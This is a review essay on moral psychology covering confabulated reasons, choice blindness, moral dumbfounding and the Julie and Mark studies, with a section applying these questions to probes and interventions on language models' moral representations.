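# Stated Moral Principles, Implicit Evaluations and Post-Hoc Rationalization in People and Language Models

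## Verdicts, principles, reasons and evaluations: what the question asks

Moral psychologists, who study how people come to judge acts right or wrong, have long suspected that people are poor at explaining their own judgments. People sometimes give reasons that did not move them, hold on to judgments they cannot support, and react on timed tasks in ways that do not match their stated views. Some researchers conclude that a person's real morality lies in fast inner reactions and that what the person says about it is mostly commentary. Others think the evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce moral judgments fluently and whose inner workings researchers can measure.

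Part of the disagreement comes from confusing things that a simple example can distinguish. Ana asks her flatmate Daniel whether her jacket looks all right. It looks terrible, but Daniel wants to spare her feelings and tells her it looks great. Their other flatmate, Maria, overhears and later says, "What he did was wrong." That is a verdict, a stated judgment on a particular case. If someone asks Maria about lying in general, she says that lying is wrong. That is a stated principle, a general moral rule that someone puts into words and accepts. If someone asks why she condemned Daniel, she says that Ana trusted him. That is a stated reason, which someone offers as the ground of a particular verdict.

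Now suppose a psychologist flashes phrases such as "lying to a friend" on a screen and times how quickly Maria classifies the word that follows each one as pleasant or unpleasant. People tend to classify an unpleasant word faster after seeing something they evaluate as bad. The psychologist infers an implicit evaluation from Maria's response times. An implicit evaluation is a fast, unintended assessment that shows in how someone performs a task, not in what they report directly.

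These four need not agree. Suppose Ana had asked her question at the party, with no other jacket to change into. Maria would have told the same lie. Levine found in *Community Standards of Deception* that people frequently say lying is wrong, yet judge it ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. Levine identified eight rules of this kind, which most people follow and recognize once someone states them. Chicago Booth, the business school, describes a participant who wanted the truth about their looks while still at home, where they could change, but not once they were out for the night. So Maria's principle is a bad summary of her verdicts, although the verdicts follow a consistent pattern. Her stated reason could be wrong too, since perhaps she was cross with Daniel about the rent. And she might react warmly to the lie on the timed task, because it was kind.

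What Maria would want for herself is a preference, not a verdict, though it is easy to mistake for one. In the *Selective (dis)honesty* studies, people sometimes rated a kind liar as more moral than someone who gave honest feedback, but they preferred the honest person when choosing feedback for themselves.

Verdicts also come in several kinds. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, separates evaluations of good and bad from judgments about norms (what is permissible, forbidden or obligatory), judgments of moral wrongness, and blame. In one experiment it reviews, people's ratings of how bad a theft was depended on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. A task that uses pleasant and unpleasant words measures evaluations of good and bad, so if its result differs from what Maria says about wrongness,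 she may have answered two different questions.

"Implicit" is also ambiguous. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, found three main meanings in the research literature: that the measurement is indirect, that the response is automatic, or that the underlying mental process works by association. They recommend dropping the word. An implicit evaluation, as defined above, is an unintended response that is measured indirectly. This definition implies nothing about association. It also doesn't imply that the person is unaware of the response, since *Automaticity and Implicit Measures* (2024), a handbook chapter, lists being unintentional and being unconscious as different features of automatic processes.

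### What it would mean to carry a moral concept

A moral concept is what a person or system uses to classify acts, people or situations as morally wrong, permissible or good. The question is which of the things distinguished above reflects that concept, and especially whether verdicts or implicit evaluations reflect it better.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main options. A concept may be a mental representation that takes part in thinking. It may be an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Or it may be an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which different people can grasp. On the first view, one looks for a state that carries the concept among the states that cause judgments. On the second, one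 looks at performance. Inner details matter less on the third view. Christopher Peacocke, who defends it, holds that the same concept can have different mental representations in different individuals.

Nobody has to settle that dispute to start testing. Roughly, something carries Maria's moral concept to the extent that it draws the lines she draws and is part of what draws them. Five carrier tests make this more exact:

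1. Sorting: does it classify cases as the person does on reflection? Maria, thinking it over, condemns the lie at home and excuses the lie at the party; "lying is wrong" condemns both, so it fails.
2. Causal role: does it produce the judgment? If Maria's flash of distaste disappeared and she condemned Daniel all the same, the flash was not producing her judgment.
3. Specificity: does it separate the morally wrong from the merely unpleasant or unwise? A reaction that is the same to the ugly jacket as to the lie does not single out wrongness.
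4. Projection: does it extend to new cases? Maria has never thought about a doctor who shades a prognosis, and a carrier of her concept should yield the judgment she will reach.
5. Correction: does it change when the person accepts a counter-argument? Daniel argues that Ana wanted encouragement and not an opinion; if Maria grants the point, the carrier should move with her.

Sorting on its own is weak evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* points out that English speakers can hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories without having any representation of /r/ that could figure in deliberate thinking. Maria might likewise sort lies reliably by some cue that plays no part in her moral thought. The causal test is meant to detect such cases, but it fits verdicts awkwardly, because a verdict is a judgment put into words and so can hardly cause that same judgment. For verdicts,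 we can instead ask whether the state Maria expresses also guides what she later thinks and does, or whether she is only saying what her flatmates expect to hear.

The specificity test excludes things that are bad but not morally wrong. In Malle's examples, breaking your leg and telling an unfunny joke are bad, but breaking someone else's leg and telling a racist joke are morally wrong. The test does not require a special moral process to draw this line. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people learn to sort acts into right, wrong and not morally relevant by the same general process they use to sort things to pack into a suitcase. On their account, a person's moral code is a large collection of learned instances, not necessarily governed by any set of principles. If they are right (and this is a theory, not a result), a stated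 principle is at best a summary that someone makes afterwards, and we should expect Maria's trouble with "lying is wrong".

The study of concepts offers a related method for projection. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, told 372 people one fact about a stranger, such as that he edged ahead of someone in a long line, and asked how likely he was to do something else, such as drive past an injured man on an empty road. Participants agreed enough to produce a shared map, on which failures of care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority lay close together and sexual or bodily impurity lay well apart. Breaches of etiquette fell among the moral violations. This is a problem for using such a map to assess specificity, although the participants were asked to predict conduct, not to judge what was wrong.

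Fast reactions look hardest to correct. A person who sees someone shove another to the ground may evaluate it as bad at once and, as Malle notes, judge differently on learning that the shove was meant to save the other from harm. It is less clear whether the fast evaluation also changes. Corneille and Hütter quote researchers who hold that first impressions can still appear in indirect measures after people stop reporting them. The tests are not neutral between the candidates, however. "On reflection" and "accepts a counter-argument" both describe things that people do largely in words, so a defender of inner evaluations could fairly object that they favor verdicts.

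### The same question for a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to continue a passage with likely next words. If asked about Daniel, it will give a verdict, and on request a principle and a reason. The big difference from Maria is that researchers can record the numbers inside the model as it answers, change them, and see what happens to the answer.

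An internal representation is a pattern in a language model's numerical activity that stands for something and can affect the model's output. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) explains that the model holds a list of numbers at each word or piece of a word. Each layer modifies the list, and the model's answer comes from the final list at the last word. If the lists for wrongful acts differ consistently from those for innocent acts, and altering that difference changes the answer, the pattern is arguably a representation of wrongness.

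A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from this activity. They record the activity for many sentences, label each sentence (for example, as moral or neutral), train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model processes all the text so far when it produces each new word, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but it need not be a full or accurate account of how the model reached it. It is the closest thing a model has to a stated reason, though Maria gives hers after the verdict.

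The five tests apply to all of this. Probes provide evidence about sorting, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reviews earlier work that found moral content readable across nearly all of a model's layers. Testing for a causal role requires an intervention like the one in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), where the researchers altered a model's moral representations as it ran and measured the change in its judgments. Experimenters can seldom intervene so directly on a person like Maria.

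It is hard to show that a component of a model responds specifically to moral content. Liga and colleagues use the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that shifts the answer could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, including whether it is rude or imprudent, or just to the word "morally", and researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with only one kind of prompt.

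### Misreported reasons and misreported verdicts

Much of the human evidence concerns confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own choice or judgment that lacks grounds and is usually false. Evidence that people misreport their reasons is not yet evidence that their verdicts misrepresent their moral concept. When Maria says that Daniel's lie was wrong, she is talking about the lie. When she says that she condemned it because Ana trusted him, she is also making a claim about what moved her. She could be bad at identifying what moved her but good at judging whether the lie was wrong.

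Outside morality, it is hardly controversial that people can have a concept without being able to explain how they apply it. McHugh and colleagues mention experiments in which people struggled to explain why they had classed an imagined creature as a cat or not a cat, and nobody would infer from this that they lack the concept of a cat. *Representations of moral violations* similarly separates the question of whether stealing a wallet is a moral violation from the question of which features people associate with wallet theft as a member of that category.

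Even the charge about reasons may be too broad. Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that people often correctly report the considerations they acted on but have little idea why those considerations struck them as reasons. On that view, Maria could be right that she had Ana's trust in mind and still not know that her irritation about the rent made it seem so important.

A more ambitious argument starts from the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that people have no direct access to their own beliefs and intentions, and work them out by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. He takes the pattern of errors in confabulation experiments as evidence. Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, grants that people make such errors but denies that they form the pattern Carruthers describes. If Carruthers is right, "I believe lying is wrong" is Maria's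 interpretation of herself, and it may well be mistaken, as her conduct at the party would suggest. But interpretations can also be accurate, and "what he did was wrong" is not on its face a report about her mind. To discredit her verdicts, one would have to show that the verdicts themselves are unreliable, for instance that they vary with factors she would reject on reflection, or that they don't help predict how she will judge the next case. The same would have to be shown of a model's verdicts, even if its chain of thought misdescribes how it reached "wrong".

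## Confabulated reasons and choice blindness

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from a study of shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, possibly because shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first thing they see. When asked for a reason, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When asked directly whether its position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misheard or the interviewer was mad.

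In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which were meant to steer a later answer. Learning "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who came across as either warm or cold. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating and insisted that these had made them dislike him.

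On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people who explain themselves in this way are judging what would plausibly move someone, using theories about behavior that they share with the people around them, rather than remembering what moved them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has probably relied on his idea of why people generally enjoy parties, and at most checked that no one he strongly dislikes was there.

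If that is right, a stranger should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can report them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file. They varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women who read the file rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. The readers' reports and the strangers' guesses correlated at between .77 and .99, where 1 is perfect agreement. For intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, both the readers' reports (.94) and the strangers' guesses (.98) matched the real effects almost perfectly. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had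 little or no relation to the real effects (−.31, .14 and .11), and the strangers' guesses were no more accurate.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct reason is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. When Maria says that she condemned Daniel's lie because Ana trusted him, she may be right, but anyone who had heard the story could have said the same. "I was cross with him about the rent" would be stronger evidence. Nisbett and Wilson do allow that people know their own histories, what they are attending to, and their own emotions and evaluations better than an observer does. So even on their view, Maria is well placed to say that she disapproves of Daniel, though not how she came to disapprove of him.

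### How much the critics leave standing

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that a shopper might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that position might have tipped a choice that depended mostly on something else, in which case a shopper who named something else was partly right. They acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too.

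Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that no evidence could refute their position as stated. They also argued that the statistical tests in the job applicant study were inappropriate, reanalyzed the data, and found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. The original correlations warrant caution in any case, because each one compares group averages for just five facts.

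Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a more constructive reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people can report whatever they were attending to if they are asked soon afterwards, and asked to remember rather than theorize. On their reading, the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed mostly broke these conditions. Often, too much time had passed. People could answer some of the questions without consulting their memories, and others were about information that was never in memory. For example, if an experimenter compares two groups and asks a member of one why she behaved differently from the other, she can't remember the answer because she never made the comparison.

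The complaint about attention applies to the stocking study much better than the complaint about delay, since the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people had announced a choice. If a shopper never noticed that she was favoring the right-hand side, she had nothing to remember and had to guess when asked for her reason. Ericsson and Simon also cite experiments in which self-reports closely match behavior. In one, people sorting cards gave reasons that fitted where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But card sorting is close to the best possible case for self-report, since people are deliberately trying out a rule that can be put into words. Whether moral judgment is like that is part of the dispute.

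Two other criticisms concern what the shoppers thought they were being asked. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued that the results don't hold up once demand characteristics are considered. These are cues in an experiment that suggest what the experimenter wants or expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking case, argued that interpreters of the case confuse a decision process with the causes of that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing, hesitating and settling on a pair without knowing that its position had influenced her. On this view she made no mistake in introspection, because she could not have introspected the influence of position.

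That seems right about introspection, but if she said that she had chosen the pair for its knit, she was still wrong about what distinguished it, since all four pairs had the same knit. So a fairly modest claim still holds, that something people haven't noticed can influence them and that they will then offer a plausible reason without any sense that they are guessing. It doesn't follow that people have no access to their own thinking, and Nisbett and Wilson said explicitly that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate.

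### Swapped faces

The stocking study is also limited because nobody can tell which shoppers were swayed. The effect of position shows up only across the group, and any particular person who took the rightmost pair might have taken it anyway. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that no experimental program had continued the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, even though it was among the most cited in consciousness research. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as the remedy.

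Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice or answer attributed to you is not the one you gave. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated it with pairs of photographs of female faces. Participants chose the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, and 70% of the swaps still counted as undetected after the experiment.

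Here the experimenter knows, for each individual, that the choice being explained never took place. If a man says he picked a woman for her smile, but only the woman he turned down was smiling, her smile cannot be why he chose the other one. Some participants gave reasons of this kind. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph in their hands, perhaps because they were remembering something true about their original choice. Some explanations may therefore have been accurate accounts of that choice rather than inventions. But the BPS Research Digest, a news service of the British Psychological Society, reported that explanations for real and swapped choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence, so a listener could not have used those signs to pick out the false ones.

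People might be expected to keep better track of their moral views than of their preferences between faces, which are matters of taste and often weak.

### The survey that reversed itself

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this on 160 people they stopped in a park in Sweden. Each participant rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Of these participants, 81 rated general principles, such as that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated statements about current issues, chosen to match the principles. The counterpart of the principle about harm was that the violence Israel had used against Hamas was morally defensible despite the civilian casualties. Other issues included government surveillance of e-mail, buying sex where prostitution is legal, and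 sheltering immigrants the Swedish government had scheduled for deportation.

The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, and the researchers had printed reversed versions of them underneath. When participants folded the first page over the back of the board to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their handwritten ratings were beside statements that now meant the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

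The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers from that page, two of which the trick had reversed. After each statement, the experimenter repeated the supposed opinion as a question to make sure the participant had understood it. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it at the time or later said that something had felt wrong. The debriefing became more specific as it went on and ended with a demonstration of the trick. The researchers excluded 36 reversals of neutral ratings, because a 5 means the same in either direction, and 13 in which the trick had failed.

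Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues. Hall and colleagues give the total as 47.2%, the midpoint of those two figures. Their overall percentages for immediate and later corrections add up to only 45.7%, so the exact total is uncertain, but on either figure participants missed more than half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

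The researchers expected principles to be easier to reverse than issues, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions, but they found no general difference. Politically active people noticed more reversals when discussing current issues than when discussing principles. Once the researchers allowed for this, the two groups detected reversals at similar rates.

Participants were more likely to catch a reversal the further their rating lay from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals when they had marked a 1 or a 9. This relationship is hard to interpret because reversing an extreme rating also changes it more. For example, a 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes a 4. People may have caught more reversals of extreme ratings because the change was larger rather than because they were more attached to the opinion.

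People who said that they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals than anyone else. However, Hall and colleagues asked only one question about moral opinions in general, and did not ask how strongly people felt about each statement. The result therefore does not show whether people with strong convictions about a particular issue, such as surveillance, are better at noticing when their answer on it has been reversed.

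The researchers transcribed participants' explanations of both reversed and unaltered answers, then removed the experimenters' words and any explicit mention of which way the rating went. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and estimated, on the same 9-point scale, what opinion each speaker was defending. Their estimates correlated at .71 with the reversed rating when participants had accepted the reversal, and at .59 with the original rating when the answer was unaltered. So people defended opinions they had never expressed at least as recognizably as the ones they had. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

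### Other explanations

Misreading is the easiest alternative explanation to address. If participants had misread the reversed statement as the original, they would have defended their original opinion, but the raters mostly judged that they had defended the opposite one.

Politeness is harder to rule out as an explanation. When a stranger in a park reads your answer back to you, defending it may feel less awkward than admitting that you got it wrong. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their views, and they point out that everyone has ticked the wrong box at some time. They also argue that the debriefing gave people an incentive to claim falsely that they had noticed the change, since otherwise they had to admit that they had argued against themselves. Johansson likewise told the BPS Research Digest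 that interviews after the face study ruled out participants being afraid to speak up. But these are the experimenters' own impressions, and evidence from situations where politeness matters less would be better.

There is some evidence that people accept swapped choices for reasons other than politeness. *From change blindness to choice blindness* describes an experiment with faces and abstract patterns in which participants took a memory test afterwards. They often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen, which politeness explains poorly. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) removed the interviewer. They altered 4,848 answers in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and participants let 55% of them stand. Participants had less to accept in this version, though, because the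 altered answer always lay just across the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, however extreme the original. It is much easier to accept that you lean slightly the other way than that you hold a passionate opposing view.

Rieznik and colleagues also tested whether people register the change without realizing it. Participants reported less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. The researchers call this unconscious detection of self-deception. However, the altered answers were always lukewarm, and people may feel less confident about lukewarm answers in general. Less direct measures may help settle this. In the Choice Blindness Lab's *Current Research* (2021), the Lund group behind the original studies described ongoing work with eye movements and pupil dilation. The group also reports that false feedback can shift later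 preferences.

The last alternative is that participants had no real opinions. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no opinion on the most visible moral controversies in their country. The average missed reversal also moved a rating by 4.4 points on a 9-point scale, which is a large shift for someone with no opinion. They also suggest a more charitable interpretation, that people who see two sides to a hard question can find good arguments for either. That may be so, but someone who is merely open-minded should still be able to notice the reversal and say that they remember giving the opposite answer.

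### Repetitions elsewhere

Other researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), a study from Singapore. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) summarizes earlier findings that many people don't notice that their choice was swapped, even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

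The rate at which people notice altered answers varies widely. In face-to-face interviews in Buenos Aires, Rieznik and colleagues altered 131 political answers and participants detected 40% of the changes, somewhat fewer than in the Swedish survey. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected 12% of the reversals in one experiment, which used a paper survey and a magic trick, and 41% in another, which used a computer and a less magical procedure. The researchers suggest that people treat their own written answers as evidence about what they think. People who see support for a policy marked in their own handwriting must conclude either that they support it or that they made a series of large errors, which seems unlikely to most of them. They can more easily believe that a computer has malfunctioned. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed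 in other ways and embarrassment would produce much the same pattern, since blaming a computer is less humiliating than blaming oneself. If the conjecture is right, accepting a reversed answer is partly a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

The Argentine studies also found that people could lose track of their answers on particular policies and still keep the political commitment those answers were supposed to express. At the end of the interviews, the experimenters told participants that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. An earlier Swedish experiment had shifted voting intentions in this way. In Buenos Aires, none of the participants who had named a candidate switched, and online, about the same share changed their intention with altered answers (5%) as without (3.9%). Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the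 questions had missed what they cared about.

### Which statements to distrust

The stocking study counts mainly against stated reasons, but it also counts a little against verdicts, because position influenced people's judgments of which pair was the best quality. That alone wouldn't be very worrying, since the stockings were identical and any preference had to rest on something irrelevant. But Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect when 378 people judged four *different* nightgowns. Judgments of quality can evidently depend on something the judge would dismiss as irrelevant. We can't tell from these studies whether moral verdicts do so to the same degree.

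Participants in the moral survey invented reasons for ratings they hadn't given, but they also didn't stick to their original opinions, which is a particular problem for stated principles. If Maria agrees that harming the innocent can sometimes be permissible, and minutes later defends the view that it never is, neither statement is much use for predicting what she will say about the next case. However, the 2012 evidence on general principles comes from 81 people and a handful of statements, and no one asked them to judge a case before or after the trick. Their verdicts on cases might have stayed the same even when their stated principles changed.

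The issues group provides weak evidence that choice blindness also affects verdicts on particular cases. Most of the issues concerned kinds of conduct, but the statement about Israel and Hamas was a verdict on a particular conflict, and Hall and colleagues found no difference in correction rates between the individual issues. With so few answers to each statement, they could easily have missed a modest difference. That conflict was also a distant war that people knew from the news, so the finding may not apply to events they witnessed themselves, such as a flatmate's lie they overheard.

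Gut feelings may not be a steadier guide to a person's real morality than what the person says. Hall and colleagues think their results partly support theories in which intuition comes first and reasons follow, but they also raise a difficulty for those theories. If people have a gut feeling about harming the innocent, then reading out and defending the opposite of what they believe should have felt wrong. Most participants apparently did this at least once without feeling that anything was wrong.

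## Moral dumbfounding: judgments kept without supporting reasons

Participants in the choice blindness survey gave reasons for moral opinions they had never expressed. Moral dumbfounding is closer to the reverse, because people keep a moral judgment of their own while admitting or showing that they have no reason for it. The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation together in France. Alone in a beach cabin one night, they decide that having sex would be interesting and fun. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom to be safe. They both enjoy it but choose not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. Researchers then ask participants whether it was OK for Julie and Mark to do this.

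The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues designed the story so that the usual objections would not apply. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports how 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia responded when asked about it. *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* (McHugh, 2018) gives the number as 30 because it counts only the final sample. Lund University issued the 2000 manuscript as a report, but it was never peer reviewed.

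The interviews compared five tasks. One was the story of Julie and Mark, and another was about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse from the lab where she works. Two tasks didn't involve judging anyone's conduct. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilized cockroach in juice and invited participants to drink the juice. In the other, the experimenter offered them two dollars to sign away their souls on a piece of paper that said it wasn't a binding contract. The fifth task, included for comparison, was the dilemma of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected people to reason about Heinz and to respond to the other tasks by intuition.

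In each case the experimenter asked for a judgment and then argued against it, mainly by saying that the act had done no harm and that being disgusting doesn't make something wrong. Some students objected to the danger of inbreeding or said that the siblings would be hurt, but in the story the siblings used two forms of birth control and weren't hurt. Afterwards, students rated how confused, irritated and confident they had felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

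At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end 32% did, and the other 68% still disapproved. Twenty-three students said they thought it was wrong but couldn't explain why, while only two said anything like this about Heinz.

The 68% figure is the share of people who didn't end up approving, not the rate of dumbfounding. Someone with a good reason to disapprove should keep disapproving, so to measure dumbfounding we also need to know that the person has no such reason. Most of the dispute is about whether that is the case.

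Researchers have counted several responses as signs of having no reason. The clearest is an admission, such as "I know it's wrong, but I can't think why." Another is an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong." A third is a tautology, such as "because it's incest." The last two are doubtful signs. If someone condemned an act "because it's theft," most of us would accept that as a good reason, since we assume a rule against theft. Visible confusion is also an unreliable sign. The original definition describes people as puzzled, but Haidt told The Believer magazine in 2005 that some participants were composed about having no explanation. Scott Murphy, the student who ran the interviews, called them "comfortably dumbfounded." Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

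### Did anyone believe the story?

The experimenter's argument depends on people accepting that no harm was done. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people didn't accept this. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Their doubts seem reasonable. The story says that the siblings felt closer afterwards, but people may doubt, from what they know of families, that this would last.

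The counter-arguments in the original interviews may have removed these doubts. To check, Royzman and colleagues interviewed another 28 students and gave them a printed list of possible reasons, along with the option of saying that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer recited the precautions that Julie and Mark had taken and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. Of the 21 students who disapproved, 19 heard this speech, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose the "no strong reason" option, most of them after the speech, and so were dumbfounded by the usual standard.

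When the interviewer then asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. So the speech had stopped them from mentioning harm without persuading them that there was none. Seventeen had also given reasons that the speech didn't address. Some said the act *could* have caused harm, and ten said incest was against the rules or immoral in itself. Seven of those ten then said they had no strong reason.

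When the interviewer pointed out that they had withdrawn reasons they still believed, the students agreed that they shouldn't have. Most said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen. This is plausible, but they were explaining their own behavior after the fact, to an interviewer who had just pointed out an inconsistency. The stocking study gives us reason to be careful with such explanations. The students' beliefs about harm are better evidence than their account of why they stopped mentioning it.

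### From 53 people to one

Royzman and colleagues then tried to estimate how many people are really dumbfounded. They surveyed 53 students over a semester. The students gave their verdict on Julie and Mark in the first survey and answered two further checks four weeks later. The gap was meant to make them less likely to tailor one answer to another.

One check asked the students again whether they could believe that the act would do no harm. The other asked whether they thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed, or wrong even if nobody is. Students who expected harm had a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, as did students who thought breaking the norm was wrong in itself. Excluding both groups left 14 students with neither reason.

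Ten of those 14 had said the siblings' behavior was OK. About two-thirds of the whole sample had said it wasn't, so this difference is what we'd expect if people's verdicts depend on their reasons. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict and another changed her mind about the principle. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he himself didn't. The last student admitted that his answers were inconsistent but left them as they were. He was the only one of the 53 (1.9%) whom the researchers counted as dumbfounded.

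They also found that students who expected damage to the relationship were much more likely to condemn the act. Physical disgust predicted condemnation too, but not once the researchers controlled for these expectations. This is weaker evidence against Haidt than it looks. The students reported their disgust about six weeks after giving their verdicts, on a scale covering gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, which might not capture a quick flash of revulsion. They could also have expected harm because they condemned the act, rather than the other way around. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, but reply that a belief formed this way still gives someone a reason to disapprove. That reply addresses whether people have reasons, but not what produced their verdicts.

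Students who had written statements like "It's just wrong" in the first survey were more likely to say, a month later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. Many of them were probably stating a principle rather than failing to find a reason.

### Risk without harm

People can accept every detail of the story and still object that Julie and Mark took a risk, because the siblings couldn't have known beforehand that things would go well. Most of us likewise condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, the reason disapproving students chose most often from the list was that the act *could* have harmed the siblings emotionally (12 of 21 students).

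Later experiments with larger online samples support this explanation. In one, 238 adults in the United States read a milder version of the story, in which Julie and Mark were first cousins. The greater they thought the risk of harm was, the more wrong they judged the act (a correlation of .64). In a second sample, disgust was strongly correlated with both perceived risk and wrongness, so the link between disgust and condemnation may partly reflect a belief that the act was dangerous. These correlations don't show what causes what. But in a further experiment, prompting people to think briefly about harms that could have happened, but didn't, made their verdicts harsher. Thoughts of risk can therefore influence these verdicts, at least when someone brings them up.

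### Endorsing a reason and being moved by it

*Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) begins its reply to Royzman with a conversation about going for a swim. John suggests it, and Pat says no because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John adds that there is a surfing competition on, so the place will be crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat agrees about the crowd, but that can't be why he declined, because he hadn't heard about it yet. Similarly, someone who agrees that Julie and Mark's relationship might suffer may not have condemned them for that reason. If so, Royzman's method excludes people who really are dumbfounded.

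McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to write down their reason before suggesting any to them. Participants read the story online, rated how wrong the behavior was and explained their rating. After they had read some counter-arguments, the researchers asked them how there could be anything wrong with behavior that hadn't harmed anyone. They could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding. They treated "it's just wrong" as a statement of principle, which made their count more conservative. Participants also chose between Royzman's two principles at the start and answered his questions about harm near the end.

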